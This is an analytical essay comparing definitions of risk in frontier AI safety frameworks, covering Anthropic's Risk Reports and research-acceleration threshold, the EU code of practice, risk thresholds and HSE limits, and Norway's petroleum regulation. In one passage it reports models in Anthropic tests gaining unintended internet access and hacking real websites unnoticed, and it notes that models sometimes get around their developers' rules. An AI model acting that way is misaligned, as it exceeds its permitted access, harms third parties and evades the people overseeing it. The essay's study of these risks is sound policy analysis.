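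The last step departs from expected loss. Anthropic thought its arguments supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. It also cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Under the consequence-and-uncertainty definition, weaker knowledge is a reason to raise a rating, and Wilson and colleagues did the same with their report card for hiring software. Anthropic had good reason to be less certain. Model 2 was its strongest model at the time, and it did not plan to release it. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident about this model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

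Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review. This weakens one argument for the lower rating, that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch a model that was behaving badly. The definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes, so a model that wrecked a safety experiment through carelessness would not count towards this rating, even though it could do as much damage as one that did so on purpose.

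In May, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In an August report, Anthropic raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A verbal scale makes such changes in rating hard to interpret, because readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

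Each Risk Report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The February report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, so the benefits include those of Anthropic's own position as well as those of any particular model. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, so the company's own staff weigh these benefits against the risks.

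### A threshold for the speed of research

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates research, starting with research on AI itself, because very fast progress could bring on all the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them.

A model could cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but no model seems close to doing so. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing the company's past technical problems, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace these staff would score about 85%.

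The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further. "Double" means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold in a year:

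- normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times
- double the rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research.

Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning. It is concerned about an improvement of between 1,000 and 10 billion times within a year, according to the Risk Report as quoted by Mowshowitz. At the normal rate of ninefold a year, that would take about three to ten years. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how likely the resulting harms were, and called them "at least plausible". OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher bar for its Critical level. One way to reach that level is for AI to cut the time needed to develop a new generation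 of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement to an amended prospectus for the company's share sale. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the announcement concerned where the company's research is heading.

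*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, after an 11-week investigation with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

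The threshold is exactly 2, so a range that wide can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. In August, Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

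Including expected progress in the threshold is sensible because tests of a finished model show how fast research was going months earlier, and a company that waited for them would add safeguards too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluator had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

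Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment and do ambitious security research. An outside expert must review the full text of a Risk Report if it covers a model that meets the threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need.

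The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives probability a more definite role. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

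The code's Safety and Security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to consider at least four dangers, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This range is much broader than Meta's list and would give an assessor a reason to consider the slow weakening of a society.

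For each danger, the developer writes risk scenarios describing how the harm could happen. It then collects evidence, including tests of the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk by the same two quantities. The estimate can be a number, a range or a verbal rating. For harm B, the invented developer could publish a probability distribution that showed how much its three experts disagreed. But it could also write "unlikely" and "very severe" in a grid, which would hide the disagreement.

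The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself, usually risk tiers. The tiers have to be measurable, include at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a margin of safety. They must refer to the model's capabilities, and the developer may add other measures, such as the estimate of risk. So although the code requires an estimate of probability and severity, a company can base its tiers on capability alone. This suits companies that already had capability thresholds, but the estimate may then have little influence on the decision.

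One of the code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Its guidance is only that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Anthropic did something similar when it counted expected progress towards its research threshold. The recital doesn't require anyone to hold back a model because the evidence is weak.

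The code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This differs from a marginal-risk argument because the earlier model must have been acceptable in its own right, so a company can't use the comparison to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible.

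The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

These scores measure how far the documents are from the methods of older safety industries. They don't measure how careful a company's engineers are or whether it follows its own policy. The criteria also favour one side of the argument about definitions, because a framework that deliberately avoids numerical probabilities will lose marks for it. Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote both papers that prefer the harm-based definition for frontier AI, also co-wrote the study. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 2025 score does not apply to the current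 version.

### The definition behind each document

None of these documents consistently follows a single definition of risk. The table shows the closest match in practice.

| Document | How probability comes in | Absolute or marginal risk | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and Risk Report | Verbal ratings, raised when knowledge is weaker | Both | Expected loss in form, consequence-and-uncertainty in the final rating |
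| OpenAI's framework (2025) | The harm must be plausible | Mainly marginal, compared with the tools of 2021 | Harm-based |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | "Expected harm", without a calculation | Mainly marginal | Expected loss in wording, harm-based in use |
| Meta's framework (2025) | The harm must be plausible | Marginal | Harm-based, for a short list of outcomes |
| EU code of practice | An estimate, in numbers or words | Mainly absolute | Harm-based |

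OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks count as harm-based because they cover injury and damage to anyone, whether or not the company would lose money. But they reduce probability to a yes-or-no judgment about whether a harm is plausible. Their thresholds are defined by capabilities, which would be hazards under ISO/IEC Guide 51. The scenarios that staff use to set the thresholds describe how those hazards could lead to harm.

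None of the four companies defines catastrophic risk by its effect on revenue or market share, so the invented developer could not treat a pandemic as a $500,000 problem under any of their frameworks. A company's objectives can still affect whether it accepts a risk. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its policy requires it to set out the benefits of continuing, "including considerations related to our mission", and that mission is an objective the company chose for itself.

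## How would a safety framework differ under each definition?

A frontier safety framework must specify whose losses count, what staff measure, what triggers a halt, who must prove what, and which responses count as dealing with a risk. Developers' published frameworks mix several definitions, so they don't show what a framework based on only one would look like. The table shows the framework a developer would most naturally write using each definition alone.

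| | Expected loss | Objectives-based | Harm-based | Consequence-and-uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count | Those of everyone the analyst includes | The organisation's | Those of anyone harmed | Those of anyone who loses something people value |
| What staff measure | One total | Effects on objectives | Probability and severity of each harm | Consequences, uncertainty and strength of knowledge |
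| What triggers a halt | A total that exceeds the benefits | A limit the organisation sets for itself | A harm that is too probable for its severity | A severe outcome that the evidence can't rule out |
| Who must prove what | Supporters of a safeguard: it prevents more loss than it costs | Managers: the objectives are safe | The developer: the remaining risk is tolerable to society | The developer: its evidence supports its estimates |
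| Which responses qualify | Anything that lowers the total | Anything that protects the objectives, including insurance | Only what makes harm less likely or less severe | The same, plus learning more |

None of the definitions contains a limit, so the entries on halting and proof are interpretations. They describe what is likely to happen if nobody adds a stricter rule.

The choice of definition could decide whether the invented model is released. Suppose the middle expert is right that harm B, the pandemic, has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. A developer that subtracts expected deaths from expected lives saved would release the model, and so would one that counts the pandemic as $500,000 of lost revenue. Under a harm-based framework with a limit of 1 in 1 million, the developer could not release the model until it added the better refusals. Under a framework based on consequences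 and uncertainty, it might have to hold the model back even with those refusals, because the new probability would still depend on one expert's guess.

### Who has to prove what

If risk is expected loss, someone has to show that a safeguard is worth its cost. British safety regulation instead puts the burden on the company, which has to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, explained the test to its inspectors of major chemical sites in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. The operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't done it. If a measure looks reasonable, the operator must adopt it unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

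This can change the safety budget substantially. By the middle expert's estimate, better refusals would prevent 9 expected deaths a year. In 2008 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, so a developer that simply balanced costs against benefits would pay up to about £15 million a year for them. HSE's guidance mentions a suggestion that costs could be as much as ten times the benefits before they became grossly disproportionate, which would raise the limit to about £150 million. If the risk is intolerable to begin with, the operator has to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

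Both calculations assume the figure of 9 deaths. Under the consequence-and-uncertainty definition, the developer would also have to justify believing the middle expert, whereas under the objectives-based definition, the developer's managers might only have to satisfy the board.

### Which responses count

The developer could respond to the pandemic risk in several ways, and whether each one counts depends on the definition:

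- Insuring the company's revenue, or making customers liable, reduces the risk only under the objectives-based definition, because transferring a risk doesn't reduce harm, as Ziosi and colleagues note.
- Better refusals and vaccine research count under every definition, although under the objectives-based one they may count only for the revenue they protect.
- Correcting the model's medical advice could offset the pandemic under expected loss, because harms A and B tie by the middle estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", which allows an organisation to accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A framework with a separate limit for each harm would not allow this exchange.
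- Research that settles the experts' disagreement reduces the risk directly only under the consequence-and-uncertainty definition.

A study can reduce uncertainty without making a pandemic any less likely, so a developer could improve its rating by commissioning research without changing the model. The research protects people only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

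The obvious trigger for a harm-based framework is a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could base them on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. The debate over which measure to use goes back to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

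The case for risk thresholds is that they are defined in terms of harm itself. Capability thresholds for hacking and biology may permit very different amounts of danger without anyone noticing, whereas expected deaths or financial losses can be compared across both. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it later estimates is acceptable. The company can look for the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit, so nobody has to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

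The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A developer that knows the limit also has a reason to estimate the risk as just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require separate assessors for each step of a scenario. In the pandemic scenario, one group might estimate how often attackers get help from the model, and another how often they then succeed in the laboratory, so that neither group could easily adjust the final figure.

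Their compromise is for a company to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures to require.

The middle expert's chain of estimates for the pandemic shows how this could work. If the developer's limit is 1 in 1 million a year, it can keep the expert's figures for an attacker getting detailed help (1 in 10) and for nobody containing the outbreak (1 in 100), and work backwards to find how capable a model may be before it needs more safeguards:

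1/10 × chance of success with the model's help × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker succeeds. Testers would then need a laboratory task that indicates whether a model's help gives an attacker a better chance than that. The expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 with the invented model's help, so the developer has to add safeguards.

This moves the uncertainty from the release decision to the choice of threshold, but doesn't remove it. If the chance that nobody contains an outbreak is really 1 in 10, the capability threshold should be 1 in 10,000. It still helps to debate the threshold early, before the company has a finished product it wants to sell. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, not determine them, and to play a larger part if estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits,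 because the harm would fall on the public.

A risk threshold also needs to specify which harms it covers and over what period. The US aviation regulator used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Without an overall limit, the hypothetical developer could split its pandemic scenario into viruses and bacteria, allow 1 in 1 million for each, and so double the total risk it permits. Koessler and colleagues point out that a biological weapon may take years to develop, so a limit that covers only harm in the next 12 months could miss the harm it causes.

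Ziosi and colleagues found many of these problems still unsolved two years later. Capability thresholds mainly reflect whether a harm is possible and often leave out threats from outside the company. If a terrorist group starts recruiting biologists, a model becomes more dangerous even though its test scores stay the same. Capability tests may not detect harm to fundamental rights at all. Companies also measure marginal risk against different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's, which makes their results hard to compare.

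Frameworks also often lack a safety margin. If a developer only just meets its risk limit by improving a model's refusals, a single new way of getting round them could put it over the limit. The frameworks usually don't explain how to combine several risks, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. A safety case could set out the reasoning, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that it can't rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety.

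### A limit for accidents that kill many people

Regulators of other dangerous industries have set numerical limits on risks of this kind. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Under its separate limits for individuals, a member of the public should not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from such an activity, and a risk below 1 in 1 million a year is broadly acceptable.

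By the limits for individuals, the pandemic looks harmless. If the middle expert is right, it adds about 1 in 800 million to each person's yearly chance of dying, which is 800 times lower than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. The limit for large accidents gives the opposite answer. Extending it in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, as HSE's inspectors did for chemical sites, gives:

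highest tolerable probability = 1/5,000 × 50/number of deaths

For 1 million deaths, the resulting limit is 1 in 100 million a year. Harm B's chance, 1 in 100,000, is 1,000 times higher. Even the lowest of the three expert estimates, 1 in 10 million, is ten times too high, so the experts' disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. By the middle estimate, better refusals would still leave the risk at 100 times the limit. Restricting access to vetted scientists, which was supposed to cut the chance to 1 in 100 million, would only just meet the limit.

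This stretches the criterion far beyond its intended range. HSE based it on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. A million deaths is 20,000 times the figure in the criterion, and the victims of a pandemic would live all over the world rather than near one industrial site. Using the criterion for AI therefore only compares the risk with what one government once tolerated, and can't show what the limit for AI should be.

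The extended limit also gives a death in a large accident no more weight than any other death. An accident exactly at the limit causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether it kills 50 people or a million. Harm A falls outside the limit only because its 10 deaths are separate events.

Some regulators give large accidents more weight than expected deaths would. The Dutch nuclear regulator divides the allowed probability by 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths, according to Koessler and colleagues. Under its formula, the probability of an accident with 50 deaths can be at most 1 in 2.5 million a year, and the limit for one with a million deaths would be 1 in 1,000 trillion. No developer could collect evidence for a probability that small. HSE instead told its inspectors to prefer expected deaths, after research cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight.

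There is no settled standard for acceptable risk that a safety framework could copy. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the maximum acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths was 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain and 1 in 1 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Those limits differ by a factor of 100,000, although both countries have long experience of such accidents.

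HSE still sees a need for an upper limit on risk. It notes in its policy document that weighing costs against benefits doesn't set one, and that society may reject some dangers, however unlikely, because the consequences are too extreme. HSE therefore normally rules out the highest risks whatever the benefits, and lets costs influence decisions about lower ones.

### Fixed guarantees in five industries

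A framework can also require protection against an extreme consequence, however likely it is. The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) do this in different ways, and they also estimate probabilities.

To assess a nuclear plant's safety, engineers assume that a pipe breaks, the reactor suddenly loses its coolant, and the safety equipment suffers its worst single failure. The plant passes only if they can show that emergency cooling would still protect the core. They then estimate the probabilities of thousands of other accident sequences. The need for both methods became clear after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that the pass-or-fail analysis was poorly suited to predict.

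Aircraft makers have to show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's stricter submarine safety programme requires physical evidence, such as measurements of hull strength, and doesn't certify submarines on the basis of probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Engineers use probabilities mainly for new hazards that lack such evidence, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

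Finance relies mostly on probabilities, and its fixed requirements are largely stress tests, in which banks show they could survive a severe recession or market crash. Cybersecurity specialists often score a software flaw by its severity, largely ignoring how likely anyone is to exploit it, while insurers press for estimates of the expected financial loss.

The fixed parts vary in strength. Passing a stress test shows only that a bank could survive the recession its regulator chose, and a severity score guarantees nothing. So the comparison is good evidence that mature industries use both methods, but weaker evidence that they all guarantee against the worst outcomes.

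Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. They accept that such proof isn't possible with current models. Nuclear engineers can list credible accidents and use physical laws to calculate what would happen, but a general-purpose model can do too many things, some of them unexpected, for anyone to write a complete list. Models also sometimes get around their developers' rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards.

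Testing alone can't establish that a model is safe. If the developer sends the invented model 100,000 varied requests for help with a dangerous virus and it refuses them all, the true failure rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, an attacker who sent another 100,000 similar requests might succeed about three times, and a clever attacker would look for requests unlike those in the test. The researchers want more work on AI systems whose safety people can prove mathematically.

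Until then, a developer can give firmer guarantees about a model's surroundings than about its behaviour. An inspector can check that a model runs only on computers with no outside connection, or that only a dozen named scientists have accounts. Such a requirement is hard to justify if risk means expected loss, because its value is then only the expected deaths it prevents. It is easier to justify when knowledge is weak, because it doesn't depend on choosing between the three experts.

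### Do definitions change what people do?

A sceptic could reply that a framework's limits, tests and guarantees determine what a developer does, and that the definition of risk makes no practical difference. A company that defines risk as expected loss can still adopt a limit of 1 in 1 million, and a company that follows ISO 31000 can make the same limit one of its objectives. On this view, a developer should spend its time choosing good metrics and decision rules, and leave the definition of risk to academics.

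Norway has provided a partial test of changing the definition. In 2015 its Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) changed the definition of risk it gave oil and gas companies from a combination of probability and consequences to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainties". The PSA explained in *Clarification of the risk concept* that it wanted to prevent important decisions from being made on too flimsy a basis.

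Standal, Holen and colleagues interviewed 12 risk professionals at four of the companies for *An uncertain risk concept?* (2023). Most now saw uncertainty as a separate and important part of risk, but they described little change in their methods. One called the focus on uncertainty an "academic issue that doesn't concern me". Some thought a good assessment of probability and consequences had always included uncertainty.

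The clearest change was that analysts felt able to discuss doubtful assumptions with managers without seeming vague or indecisive, because they could point to the new definition. One risk manager with more than 30 years' experience said that readers used to have to search a report for its assumptions, and thought analysts had become more open about them. But the manager wasn't sure whether the new definition or a maturing industry was the reason.

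Haavik, Kongsvik and Vigen (2023) interviewed both company employees and consultants, and found that the new definition had somewhat more effect. People were generally more aware of uncertainty, and the definition had led directly to some changes in the tools for analysing risk. But companies understood uncertainty in different ways, which made it harder for the regulator to audit them in a structured manner. An AI regulator that adopted the same definition could have similar trouble unless it also specified how to grade the evidence.

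There is less evidence about managers' decisions. Standal and colleagues suspect that the largest effect may be on the people who receive the analyses, but they didn't interview those people. *Redefinition of Risk in Norwegian Petroleum*, a 2023 conference paper, draws on interviews with only seven operational decision-makers. The Research Council of Norway's *Consequences of fundamental changes in risk regulation* describes a project that, from 2021 to 2024, also studied the change through documents and interviews. Interviews can show how people think their work has changed, but they can't establish what the companies would have decided under the old definition, or whether the new one prevented any accidents.

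The change was also mild. PSA wrote that it "imposes no new requirements", and Norwegian companies design their own systems for meeting the regulator's safety goals. The main standard for analysing risk at offshore facilities kept its 2010 text until 2024. So it isn't surprising that most analysts carried on much as before. This supports the sceptic's view that a new definition does little without new rules.

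But the Norwegian change mainly affected how analysts describe uncertainty. Harm to a worker on an oil platform counted under both the old and new definitions. For frontier AI, moving from the objectives-based definition to the harm-based one would change whose losses a company has to consider, and the Norwegian interviews provide no evidence about that kind of change.
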